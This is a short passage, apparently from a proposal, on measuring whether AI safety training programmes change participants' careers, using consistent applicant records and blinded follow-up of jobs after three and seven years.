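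A British figure would require every programme to record each applicant's university at the time of applying, and to use the same identifier for anyone who applies to several programmes. After perhaps three and seven years, assessors who didn't know which applicants had won places would look up each applicant's job, noting when they had started and whether they worked on safety or capabilities. The start dates would show how many people had only entered the field sooner than they otherwise would have. Cambridge AI Safety Hub has already advertised for someone to build the systems that move people from interest in AI safety to work on it, and that person could also keep these records.
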